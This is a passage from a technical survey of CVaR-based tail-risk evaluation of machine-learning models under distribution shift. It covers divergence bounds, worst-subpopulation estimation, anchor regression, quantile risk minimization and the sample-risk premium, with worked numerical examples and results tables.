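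The bound also applies only to the loss used to compute CVaR. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) compares shifts chosen to damage a model's accuracy with shifts chosen to damage the decisions made from its predictions, such as who receives a limited resource. In one example, the worst shift for accuracy caused only 14% as much decision loss as the worst shift for decisions. A low CVaR on prediction error is therefore weak evidence of low decision loss when the two losses depend on the predictions differently.

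### Cases missing from the test data

Reweighting cannot give probability to a case that had none. If the test distribution contains fog but no snow, CVaR does not bound the loss on snowy roads at any α. The same applies to new combinations of input and outcome. When a sender whose messages were always legitimate starts sending spam, the messages may look familiar, but the pairing of that sender with the label "spam" is new.

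An experiment by Duchi and Namkoong is consistent with this limit, although it concerns training and uses a different f-divergence. They trained digit classifiers mainly on handwritten images and tested them on typed ones. When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, robust training cut the error on typed digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. When the training data had no typed digits, the error fell only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.63% to 38.39%. They suspect the gains were sometimes small because the typed test set was not the worst case their method guards against.

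Other guarantees allow for new cases. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one into the other, so nearby unseen cases count as a small change. If moving a case by one unit changes its loss by at most K, CVaR changes by at most K times the Wasserstein distance, divided by α. Mulumudi and colleagues prove a more general version, though they print the factor as 1/(1 − α), which fits the opposite convention for α. Applying the bound requires knowing K. Duchi and Namkoong note that training against all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance is computationally difficult except in restricted settings.

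A simpler remedy is available when every loss lies between 0 and a maximum B. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the distance between P and a new distribution P′ is ε, CVaR changes by at most Bε/α. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026), a paper on market-making, gives a short proof:

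1. Choose the threshold t that minimizes the CVaR formula under P. It can always lie between 0 and B.
2. Use the same t under P′. It may not be the best threshold there, so CVaR under P′ is at most t + E_P′[(L − t)₊]/α.
3. Subtract CVaR under P, which is t + E_P[(L − t)₊]/α. The t cancels, leaving the difference between the two average excesses, divided by α.
4. The excess always lies between 0 and B, so its average can differ by at most Bε between the two distributions. The difference in CVaR is therefore at most Bε/α.
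5. Swap P and P′ to get the same limit in the other direction.

In the example of the growing group, suppose the maximum loss is 5 and 1% of the data are of a kind missing from the test distribution. CVaR at α = 0.25 can then rise by at most 5 × 0.01/0.25 = 0.2, from 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing by α allows for the missing cases also becoming more common, since 1% of cases could quadruple to 4%, each with a loss of 5. If they make up only 1% of the data after the whole shift, average loss is at most 1.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.15. The developer has to assume the 1% figure in both calculations, because the test data contain no evidence about it. Once ε reaches α, the total variation limit is at least B, so it is no tighter than the maximum loss itself.

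This addition also helps with shifts that exceed the cap on only a few cases. If the mean of a normally distributed input shifts by half a standard deviation, the density ratio has no maximum, so strictly no α above 0 covers the shift. At α = 0.2, however, only about 0.02% of the new probability lies above the cap, which adds at most 0.0002 × B to the limit.

*RAMAC* (2025), a paper on training agents from recorded data, proves the total variation limit another way. It pairs random draws from the two distributions so that they differ with probability ε, then shows that CVaR changes by at most the average difference between paired values divided by α. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) replaces total variation with the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the share of losses at or below each value. This gap is never larger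 than the total variation distance and can be far smaller. For example, if losses are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99 and each rises by 0.005, the old and new losses share no values. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, while the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions is only 0.01.

The limit is weaker when the loss has no maximum. Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is finite and below a known value under both distributions, with λ between 0 and 1. The limit on the change in CVaR is then proportional to ε^(λ/(1+λ))/α. With λ = 0.5, the power of ε is 1/3, so making the shift a thousand times smaller reduces the limit only tenfold. They prove that no higher power of ε is possible under that assumption.

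### Bounds from an auxiliary distribution

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, limit the CVaR of one loss X using a different loss Y that is easier to observe or simulate. Suppose the cumulative functions of X and Y differ by at most ε everywhere and neither loss exceeds B. If ε is less than α, then

CVaR_α(X) ≤ (ε/α) B + (1 − ε/α) CVaR_{α−ε}(Y).

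In the worst case, a share ε of the probability moves to the maximum loss B. These cases fill part of the tail, and the worst α − ε of Y fills the rest. There is also a lower limit, which applies when α + ε is at most 1:

CVaR_α(X) ≥ (1 + ε/α) CVaR_{α+ε}(Y) − (ε/α) CVaR_ε(Y).

This is the average of Y over the next α of cases after removing the worst ε. In the example of the growing group, let Y be the loss before the shift, with B = 5, α = 0.25 and ε = 0.05. The CVaR of Y is 1.1, and these formulas place the CVaR of X between 0.8 and 2.0. The simpler limit of Bε/α gives a range from 0.1 to 2.1, so the formulas mostly improve the lower bound.

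When only n samples of Y are available, Pariente and Indelman enlarge ε by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the allowed probability that a limit fails. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this adds about 0.039, which is large if α is 0.05. They tested the method on a mixture of five normal distributions cut off at −1 and 1, using a single truncated normal distribution as the substitute. Sampling the substitute and computing both limits was about 3.17 times faster than sampling the mixture and estimating its CVaR.

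They measured ε in that test by simulating both distributions. Someone evaluating a model before a shift cannot do this, because the losses under the new distribution don't exist yet. The range the formulas give for CVaR is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about ε used to compute it.

### CVaR over random changes to an input

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw small random perturbations of each test image within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and take the CVaR of the loss over those perturbations at α = 0.05. They then average the results over the test images. This score measures how badly a model does on the worst 5% of perturbations of a typical image. Because it averages over images, it can still be low for a model that fails completely on a rare kind of image.

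They also developed a training method that minimizes this kind of CVaR. On the image benchmarks CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, it had the lowest score of the methods they compared. Because the method trains for nearly the same quantity, this is expected, and their separate accuracy measures are more informative. The table compares three methods on CIFAR-10, including DALE, a form of adversarial training (training on perturbations chosen to cause errors).

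| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Images classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| CVaR over perturbations | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Training for CVaR greatly improved resistance to random perturbations and reduced accuracy on unchanged images by about half a percentage point. It gave no protection against an attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation. The pattern was the same on SVHN, where accuracy under attack was 3.11% with CVaR training, compared with 54.89% for the best adversarial method. On MNIST, the figures were 26.03% and 94.76%.

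At α = 0.05, CVaR bounds the average loss under any change that makes each perturbation at most 20 times as likely as it was under random sampling. An attacker who always uses the same harmful perturbation exceeds this limit at any useful α, because random sampling would almost never produce that perturbation. CVaR therefore suits a camera with random sensor noise, even if the noise is somewhat worse in use than in testing, but it should not serve as evidence of security.

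## The case for CVaR over groups and environments

The individual cases with the worst losses, which CVaR averages over, may have nothing in common except random noise or wrong labels. One remedy is to average the losses within groups of similar cases, then compute CVaR over the group averages.

Wrong labels can reverse a comparison. Suppose two binary classifiers predict the correct label on every case, but the first gives it a probability of 99% and the second gives it 90%. The logistic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. If 2% of the recorded labels are wrong, the first classifier has a loss of 4.61 on those cases and the second has a loss of 2.30.

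| Probability given to the correct label | Average loss | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.98 |

CVaR ranks the second model higher, although the first is better on every correctly labeled case. Mislabeled cases make up 2% of the data but 40% of the tail.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found a similar weakness in training. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, training for CVaR gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training cases with the highest losses under ordinary training, CVaR training became stable and accurate. This result alone is weak evidence, because removing hard cases may also remove members of a hard group. They got clearer evidence by flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random, which reduced performance slightly under ordinary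 training and severely under CVaR training.

Their remedy is to discard a fixed share of the highest-loss cases before computing the tail. This also discards a real minority if the model does badly enough on it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) studies the same problem formally, seeking error guarantees and efficient algorithms. Averaging within groups removes the need to guess which high losses are errors. If the wrong labels in the example fall evenly across groups, every group's average loss is 0.10 under the first model and 0.15 under the second, so CVaR over groups ranks the models correctly.

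### Taking the tail over chosen attributes

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia let the evaluator choose a set of attributes Z, such as a patient's age and race or an image's region and year. The conditional loss μ(Z) is the expected loss among cases that have the same Z. Their measure, W_α, is the CVaR of μ(Z). By the same reweighting argument as for single cases, it is the highest average loss in any subpopulation of share α defined by Z alone.

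The choice of Z determines how cautious the measure is. If Z contains the whole input and the outcome, and the model is deterministic, W_α equals CVaR over single cases. If Z is only age, the measure ignores differences among people of the same age. Combinations of attributes can matter more than any one of them. In a set of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia found that a dosing model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. Because Z can hold many attributes, including continuous ones, the evaluator doesn't have to list the combinations in advance.

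Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting α for the warfarin patients to the share of the least common race among patients aged 50 or over, which was 5%.

### Estimating the conditional loss

Each patient in the test set supplies one loss, while W_α depends on the average loss of all patients with the same attributes. With three or four large groups, an evaluator can simply average. With dozens of attributes, almost every patient is unique. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore estimate W_α in stages:

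1. Split the test data into two or more parts, and set one part aside.
2. On the rest, fit a regression that predicts the model's loss from Z. Call its prediction μ̂(Z).
3. On the part set aside, compute the CVaR of μ̂(Z) and add a correction, explained below.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Without the correction, this is a plug-in estimate, so the regression's errors carry over into it. Suppose ten equally large groups all have a true conditional loss of 1.0, but by chance the regression predicts 1.2 for five of them and 0.8 for the others. At α = 0.5 the plug-in estimate is 1.2, because taking the tail selects the groups whose predictions are too high. A regression that smooths heavily makes the estimate too low, because it pulls the predictions for high-loss groups toward the overall average.

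To a first approximation, the plug-in error is the average amount by which predictions exceed actual losses in the predicted tail:

W_α(μ̂) − W_α(μ) ≈ −E[τ̂(Z)(L − μ̂(Z))].

Here L is the observed loss, and τ̂(Z) is 1/α for cases whose predicted loss is in the highest fraction α and 0 for the rest. The evaluator can estimate the expectation on the right from the losses set aside and add it to the plug-in estimate to cancel the error. In the example, the fresh losses in the five selected groups average about 1.0, which is 0.2 below the prediction, so the correction of −0.2 lowers the estimate to 1.0.

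When no predictions tie and exactly a fraction α of the set-aside cases fall in the predicted tail, the predicted losses cancel out of the corrected estimate, which then equals the average observed loss of the cases that the regression ranked worst. The regression only has to find the high-loss subpopulation, because the observed losses are used to measure its average loss.

Small ranking mistakes have little effect on the estimate, because a case wrongly placed just inside the tail has nearly the same expected loss as the case it displaced. Li, Namkoong and Xia proved that the corrected estimate has an error of order 1/√n for n test cases, even when the regression's error shrinks only slightly faster than n^(−1/3). The proof assumes, among other things, that conditional losses do not tie at the edge of the tail, so it doesn't directly apply to a few discrete groups. In a simulation with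 a true W_α of 0.647 at α = 0.3, their two-stage estimates approached that value as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000.

Large ranking mistakes are more serious. If the regression misses the worst subpopulation, it selects one with a lower average loss, and the correction cannot fix this. The estimated loss then tends to be too low, especially when a rare combination of attributes has few test cases.

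### The smallest safe subpopulation

An evaluator who can't choose α may find it easier to state the highest acceptable average loss. Li, Namkoong and Xia define α* as the smallest α at which W_α stays within that limit, and propose it as a certificate of robustness. A smaller α* is better, because the limit then holds for smaller subpopulations.

The earlier model has a loss of 2.0 on 10% of users and 0.5 on the others. If Z identifies the 10%, then W_α = 0.5 + 0.15/α for any α of at least 0.1. With a limit of 1.1, α* is 0.25, so every subpopulation that makes up at least a quarter of users has an average loss of at most 1.1. With a limit of 0.8, α* rises to 0.5.

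To estimate α*, an evaluator computes W_α at different values of α and searches for the value at which W_α crosses the limit. Li, Namkoong and Xia proved a bound on the relative error of this estimate, which applies unless the true α* is below a minimum chosen beforehand. Like W_α, the certificate covers only subpopulations that Z can describe, and it assumes that cases with a given Z will be as hard in future as they are in the test data.

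### Warfarin dosing

The warfarin dataset has 4,788 patients, whose clinicians found each correct dose by trial and error. The correct dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten. Earlier research had found that linear regression predicted the dose at least as well on average as more complicated methods. Li, Namkoong and Xia tested whether this was also true for the worst subpopulations. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a version that shrinks the coefficients), random forests and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose, and Z included every feature in the data.

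The four models had similar values of W_α at every α examined, down to 0.05. This supports using linear regression, the simplest of the four, but the tail measure gave no reason to change a choice made on average loss. It did show that all four models performed unevenly, with loss in the worst 5% reaching about six times the average. The experiment had no later or separate group of patients, so it could not test whether W_α predicts performance after a shift.

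### Satellite images

The satellite experiment did include a real shift. The task was to assign each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use. Li, Namkoong and Xia estimated W_α on validation images from 2013 or earlier, then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the four models were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. These were DPN-68 and two versions of a network called DenseNet, one with ordinary training (ERM) and one with training meant to find patterns that hold across environments (IRM). The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, was first trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

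| Model | Earlier loss | Later loss | Later loss, Africa | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy | Later accuracy, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

On the earlier images, DenseNet IRM had a better average loss than CLIP, but CLIP had a better W_α, and CLIP's advantage grew as α shrank. On the later images, CLIP did best by every measure in the table. DenseNet IRM had the second-lowest loss but the lowest overall accuracy.

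The result is weaker than it looks, because the tie in average loss was artificial. CLIP's actual average loss on the earlier images was 1.6, well below the others. Li, Namkoong and Xia raised it to match that of the worst model, to see whether W_α could detect CLIP's robustness when average loss could not. They did this by adjusting CLIP's temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its answers. Without the adjustment, someone choosing by average loss would also have picked CLIP. Someone choosing by accuracy would not have picked DenseNet IRM either, since it was the least accurate of the four from the start.

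The temperature adjustment may also have helped CLIP on the tail measure. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the 62 categories, which raises the loss on confident right answers and lowers it on confident wrong ones. CLIP's loss rose only from 2.78 on the earlier images to 3.08 in Africa while its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.38, which suggests that its probabilities were spread out. Its low loss in Africa is therefore partly due to its low confidence. The differences in accuracy are better evidence because temperature does not affect them.

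In two further comparisons, Li, Namkoong and Xia chose versions of CLIP with about the same accuracy and average loss as a weaker ImageNet model.

| Pair | Earlier loss | W_α at α = 0.1 | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 / ResNet-18 | 2.84 / 2.84 | 3.47 / 5.05 | 0.45 / 0.40 |
| CLIP WiSE-27 / VGG-11 | 3.07 / 3.06 | 3.54 / 6.07 | 0.48 / 0.45 |

W_α again chose the model that did better later. But all three comparisons set CLIP against ImageNet models on the same shift, so any criterion that favored CLIP would have done equally well. With four models, a random choice finds the best one a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that W_α can separate models with equal average losses, and that it did so in the right direction here. Estimating how often it would choose correctly requires many unrelated models and several shifts.

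The choice of Z also had a large effect. With only region and year in Z, the worst-case losses were fairly mild. Adding the true category raised them sharply for every model, because some categories are much harder than others.

### Which attributes may shift

In *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) developed a related method that allows some attributes to shift while others keep their distribution. They applied it to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital. Because hospitals differ in how often they order lab tests, they let test orders shift while keeping the mix of ages, sexes and diagnoses the same.

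They then checked an estimate at another hospital. The first hospital had ordered a lab test for 11% of patients and the second for 23%, which they translated into α = 0.47. This is close to 11/23, the value given by the rule for a growing group. The ordinary model's accuracy at the second hospital nearly equaled the estimated worst-case accuracy at that α. A valid bound only requires the accuracy to be no lower than the estimate, so this bound was also tight. This is only one comparison, but it tests the estimate more directly than the satellite experiment does, because it compares predicted performance with observed performance.

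In the same study, the models' results depended heavily on what was allowed to shift. Clinical experts thought that at most half of patients would ever receive a test, which corresponds to α = 0.21. For shifts up to that size, a model trained to be insensitive to test ordering stayed above the safety line, the accuracy of always predicting the more common diagnosis. The ordinary model fell below the line once α was under 0.35. When demographics and disease could shift too, both models fell below it after even a small shift, and their worst-case accuracies were nearly identical. An evaluator who tested only this broader shift would have rejected both models and seen little difference between them.

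Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof contains errors and that their estimate lacks the debiasing property claimed for it. The match at the second hospital doesn't depend on the proof, but one match isn't enough to show that the estimate is reliable in general.

### Noise that differs between groups

Averaging within a group removes the luck of single cases but leaves the group's general level of noise. For squared error, Londschien writes the expected loss in an environment e, such as one hospital or one day, as

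R_e = μ_e² + σ_e².

Here μ_e is the mean residual, the average of the actual value minus the prediction, and σ_e² is the variance of the residuals around that mean. A μ_e far from zero means that predictions in the environment are systematically too high or too low, while a large σ_e² may only mean that outcomes there are hard to predict. CVaR over groups uses the sum, so it can select an environment for either reason.

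Suppose 10% of cases come from a noisy hospital where two models, F and G, both have a mean residual of 0 and a variance of 9. Another 10% come from a hospital with new equipment, where the variance is 1 for both models but F's predictions are too high by 2 on average. F's loss there is 2² + 1 = 5, and G's is 1. Both models have a loss of 1 everywhere else. At α = 0.1 the tail contains only the noisy hospital, so both models have a CVaR of 9 and F's systematic error doesn't affect the comparison. At α = 0.2, F's CVaR is 7 and G's is 5.

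CVaR is still a valid bound here, since the average loss would rise if the noisy hospital supplied more patients. But noise that no model can remove gives no reason to prefer one model to another. One remedy is to subtract a reference from each environment's loss, such as the loss of the best possible model in that environment. Londschien points out that when the inputs are noisier in some environments, the residual variance depends on the model's coefficients, so a reference that doesn't depend on the model cannot cancel all the noise.

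### CVaR anchor regression

Londschien handles the two parts of the loss separately when training a linear model. CVaR anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimize

(average of σ_e² over environments) + γ × CVaR_α(μ_e²).

The method applies CVaR only to each environment's squared mean residual, so an environment does not get extra weight just because its data are noisy. The parameter γ controls how strongly the method penalizes systematic errors. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, and the method reduces to anchor regression, an earlier technique that penalizes the average squared mean residual.

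Londschien's main example has two inputs and two types of environment. In the common type, which makes up 90% of the data, the first input shifts by 1 in either direction and the outcome has a noise variance of 2. In the rare type, the second input shifts by 3 in either direction and the noise variance is 1. Hidden factors influence both the inputs and the outcome, so the inputs help prediction, but relying on them leads to larger errors when they shift.

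Ordinary anchor regression measures shifts by their average square. This is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 for the first input and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for the second, so the method treats the two inputs alike. To cover the rare shift of 3, it needs γ = 10, which also guards against a shift of 3 in the first input that never occurs. CVaR anchor regression with α = 0.1 covers the rare shift at γ = 1 and guards against a shift of only 1 in the first input. Solving the example's equations gives these expected losses:

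| Method | Common type | Rare type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| CVaR over environment losses, α = 0.1 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 | 3.58 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 3.45 | 2.45 | 3.35 |

CVaR over environment losses slightly increases the loss on the rare type. Noise gives the common type the higher loss under ordinary least squares, so the method prioritizes reducing the loss on that type. CVaR anchor regression has a lower loss than anchor regression on both types, but a higher average loss than ordinary least squares.

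The method's guarantee is exact, because its objective equals the highest expected squared error over a specified set of shifts. When α is no larger than the smallest environment's share, that set contains the training shifts, their opposites and every mixture of these, all multiplied by √γ. At γ = 4, it includes shifts twice as large as any in the training data. CVaR over groups gives no such guarantee, because it only reweights environments that have already occurred.

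The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. All the variables must depend linearly on one another, and a new environment can shift them but not change how they are related. The noise must be uncorrelated with the variables that identify the environment, and in a new environment it must follow the overall training distribution. So even if the guarantee covers the shift at a particular hospital, it does not bound the loss there when the hospital's noise is above average. The method also has no advantage in some situations. If the noise is the same in every environment, the method gives the same model at γ = 1 as CVaR over group losses. If the shifts follow a normal distribution centered on zero, it is equivalent to anchor regression with a larger penalty, and its coefficients vary more from sample to sample than those of anchor regression with the same effective penalty.

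Small groups also reintroduce noise. If an environment has n_e cases, and its residuals have mean μ_e and variance σ_e², the expected value of the estimated squared mean residual is μ_e² + σ_e²/n_e. With a true mean of 0 and a variance of 4, the expected estimate is 0.4 for ten cases and 0.004 for a thousand. The group of ten will therefore often look worse than a large group whose predictions are off by 0.5 on average (a squared mean residual of 0.25). Subtracting an estimate of σ_e²/n_e can correct for this, but the training problem is then no longer convex, and taking the tail of the noisy corrected values introduces further bias.

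Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, treating each pickup zone as an environment. Londschien trained the models on about six million trips from July 2019 and tested them on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, reducing α and γ together lowered the CVaR of the zone losses at α = 0.1 and left the mean loss about the same. This result covers one shift in one city and concerns a training method, but an evaluator could use the same decomposition to report the tail of the squared mean residuals next to the tail of the losses. The squared mean residual is not enough alone, because a model that is 2 too high for half of a group and 2 too low for the other half has a mean residual of zero.

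### Worst-group loss and quantiles

Worst-group loss is the highest average loss of any group. CVaR over groups equals it when α is no larger than the worst group's share. Worst-group loss suits a short list of groups that all matter and all have enough test cases. With hundreds of groups, it still depends on a single one, which may be tiny or unusually noisy.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a quantile of the environment losses, which is VaR over environments. The quantile is appealing because it has a direct interpretation. At α = 0.1, a new environment has at least a 90% chance of a loss no higher than the quantile, provided it comes from the same distribution of environments as the old ones. Like any VaR, however, the quantile does not depend on how high the losses are in the remaining 10% of environments.

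They trained models to identify animals in photographs from 243 camera traps and tested them on 48 others. The table gives losses over the test cameras, with the tail fraction each quantile method used in training.

| Training method | Mean | VaR at α = 0.1 | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Worst-group | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.25 | 1.05 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
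| Quantile, α = 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Worst-group training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst test camera, so a low worst-group loss in training does not guarantee a low loss on new groups. Quantile training at α = 0.25 improved the VaR but had a slightly higher loss on the worst camera than ordinary training. Quantile training at smaller α lowered all three losses. Eastwood and colleagues caution that 48 cameras may not represent the wider distribution, and that the test cameras may have been harder than the training ones.

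Another of their experiments tested a shift that no reweighting of the training environments could produce. The task was to classify digits as low or high. Red digits were in the low class 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Worst-group training reached 29.0% accuracy, against 27.9% for ordinary training, because color was a reliable clue in both training environments. Quantile training reached 71.4%. It smooths the distribution of environment losses so that the tail extends beyond the highest loss observed. At a small enough α, this favors a model whose loss is the same in every environment, which requires ignoring color and using the digit's shape.

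All of these measures need a reasonable number of environments. Several common benchmarks for this kind of shift have only four or six. Eastwood and colleagues could not compare tails meaningfully on those benchmarks, so they reported average accuracy.

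## The case for CVaR over repeated training on small datasets

Developers often have to choose an estimator, the procedure that turns a training set into a model, before they know what data it will receive. Testing one fitted model is not enough to evaluate the estimator. For example, a hospital group might fit a separate risk model at each of 50 hospitals from a few hundred patient records. With so few records, one hospital's sample may contain almost no patients with kidney disease, and its model may then have large losses on ordinary kidney patients because of an unlucky training set.

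*Generalization error for decision problems* (2018) distinguishes the error of a fitted classification rule from the expected error of the algorithm that produced it. It uses a linear classifier to show that the two need not converge even as the training set grows without limit. It suggests that percentiles of the error over training sets may be more meaningful than the average for choosing a sample size.

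### Three ways to take the tail

Suppose an estimator has two equally likely training sets, and we test both resulting models on the same five equally likely cases.

| | Test losses | Average loss | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from training set 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model from training set 2 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 6 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

These losses give three different measures of tail risk at α = 0.2:

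- Pooled CVaR is 5.5. It puts all ten losses together and averages the worst two, 5 and 6. This answers how bad the worst 20% of predictions are over many rounds of training and use.
- The average of the two CVaRs is 3.5. This answers how bad the tail of one model is, on average over training sets.
- The CVaR of the two average losses is 2.8. This answers how high the average loss is for models from the unluckiest 20% of training sets. Training set 2 has a probability of one half, so it fills that tail by itself.

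Pooled CVaR is never lower than the other two measures, because it takes the worst fifth of all predictions, whichever models they come from. The average of the CVaRs takes the worst fifth of each model's predictions, and the CVaR of average losses takes every prediction from the worst models. Either of these two can be the higher one. If one model had a constant loss of 1 and the other a constant loss of 5, the average of the CVaRs would be 3 and the CVaR of the averages would be 5. Average loss is the same whether we average within models first or pool everything, and in the original example it is 1.9.

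A hospital that already has its model should care about that model's own CVaR, which is either 1.0 or 6.0. Pooled CVaR is more useful to someone choosing an estimator in advance, or to an organization that trains many models and checks few of them. If developers could reliably detect and discard models like the second one, pooled CVaR would overstate their risk. With a small dataset, though, they have few cases left for this check, and sampling error on those cases can hide large tail losses.

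### Post-sample regret and the sample-risk premium

Besbes and Rieger compare an estimator's pooled CVaR with the best CVaR available to someone who knows the true distribution. They call the difference regret and split it into two parts:

pooled CVaR − best CVaR = (average CVaR − best CVaR) + (pooled CVaR − average CVaR).

The expected post-sample regret is the average CVaR minus the best CVaR, or how much worse the fitted models are, on average, than the best one. The sample-risk premium is the pooled CVaR minus the average CVaR, or the tail risk added because different training sets give different models. If the best possible CVaR in the example is 1.0, the total regret is 4.5, of which 2.5 is post-sample regret and 2.0 is the premium.

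Post-sample regret can't be negative, because no fitted model has a lower CVaR than the best one. The premium can't be negative either. CVaR can be computed by minimizing a formula over a threshold t. Averaging the CVaRs allows each model its own threshold, but pooled CVaR requires one threshold for all models, and this restriction cannot lower the minimum.

In the example, the best threshold is 1 for the first model, while any threshold from 5 to 6 is best for the second. With a shared threshold of 5, the formula gives 5 for the first model and 6 for the second, an average of 5.5. With separate thresholds, it gives 1 and 6, an average of 3.5. The premium is zero exactly when a single threshold is best for essentially every model the estimator produces, which is the case if training always gives the same model.

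The premium can be positive even when every choice is optimal. In an example from Besbes and Rieger, a decision-maker can accept a fixed loss of 1 or a gamble that costs 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, both options have a CVaR of 1, since the worst half of the gamble's outcomes contains equal shares of 2s and 0s. The decision rule is based on one past outcome of the gamble: take the fixed loss if that outcome was 2 and the gamble if it was 0.

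This rule has a loss of 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16, and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half includes all the 2s and 1s and some of the 0s, so pooled CVaR is (3/16 × 2 + 4/16 × 1) / (1/2) = 1.25. Post-sample regret is zero and the premium is 0.25. Any fixed choice would avoid the premium. But nobody who follows the rule ends up with a choice whose own CVaR is worse than another's, so the premium matters only to someone who cares about the tail across many uses of the rule.

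### How quickly the two parts shrink

Besbes and Rieger study the rule that picks the action with the lowest CVaR on the training data. Under their conditions, the distance between the chosen action and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. How quickly regret shrinks depends on the losses near the edge of the tail.

| Regime | Losses near the edge of the tail | Post-sample regret | Sample-risk premium |
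|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Spread continuously | 1/n | 1/n |
| Atomic | Many tied at one value, which changes with the action | 1/n | 1/√n |

An example of the atomic regime is a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. Whenever demand exceeds the order, the shop sells out and earns the same profit, which depends on the size of the order.

The premium differs between the regimes because the threshold formula has a different shape near its minimum in each. A shared threshold differs from each action's own best threshold by an amount of order 1/√n. When losses are spread smoothly, the formula is curved like a bowl, so the premium is proportional to the square of this difference. When losses are tied, the formula is V-shaped, and the premium is proportional to the difference itself. Halving the premium therefore takes about twice as much data in the smooth regime and four times as much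 in the atomic regime.

Even in the smooth regime, the premium can be much larger than the post-sample regret. Close to the best action, total regret is proportional to

MSE + K × variance,

where MSE is the mean squared distance between the chosen action and the best one, and the variance is that of the chosen action across training sets. K depends on α and on the distribution of outcomes. For squared-error loss, Besbes and Rieger calculated these values:

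| Outcome distribution | K at α = 0.2 | K at α = 0.05 | K at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.228 | 0.637 | 1.33 |
| Exponential | 1.56 | 8.76 | 47.9 |
| Lognormal | 34.7 | 428 | 3,900 |

MSE is squared bias plus variance, so variance counts 1 + K times as much as squared bias. Suppose one estimator has no bias and a variance of 1.0, and another has a squared bias of 2.0 and a variance of 0.5. The unbiased estimator has the lower MSE, 1.0 against 2.5. With K = 8.76, however, their regrets are in the ratio 9.76 to 6.88, so the biased but more stable estimator has the lower pooled CVaR. When the training set is small, this is a reason to consider stronger regularization, which makes a model less sensitive to its training data.

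In their numerical examples, the premium made up about 74% to 97% of regret.

| Example | Training cases | Premium's share of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, exponential outcomes, α = 0.05 | 100 | 74.4% |
| | 1,600 | 84.8% |
| Squared error, lognormal outcomes, α = 0.05 | 100 | 93.4% |
| | 1,600 | 93.5% |
| Shop's order, uniform demand, α = 0.1 | 110 | 76.3% |
| | 6,430 | 97.3% |

The squared-error examples cut off the distributions at a high value, which changes K slightly. For the lognormal distribution, K is 418, but the premium was only 14 times the post-sample regret at 1,600 cases. K can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the premium at realistic sample sizes.

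The premium can also be a large share of total regret when that total is small. In the shop example, with demand between 0 and 1, the best order earns an average of 0.0125 over the worst 10% of outcomes. Total regret is about 0.0098 with 110 training cases, which is most of that profit, but only 0.0014 with 6,430. The premium's share rises because post-sample regret shrinks faster than the premium does.

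### When more data does not help

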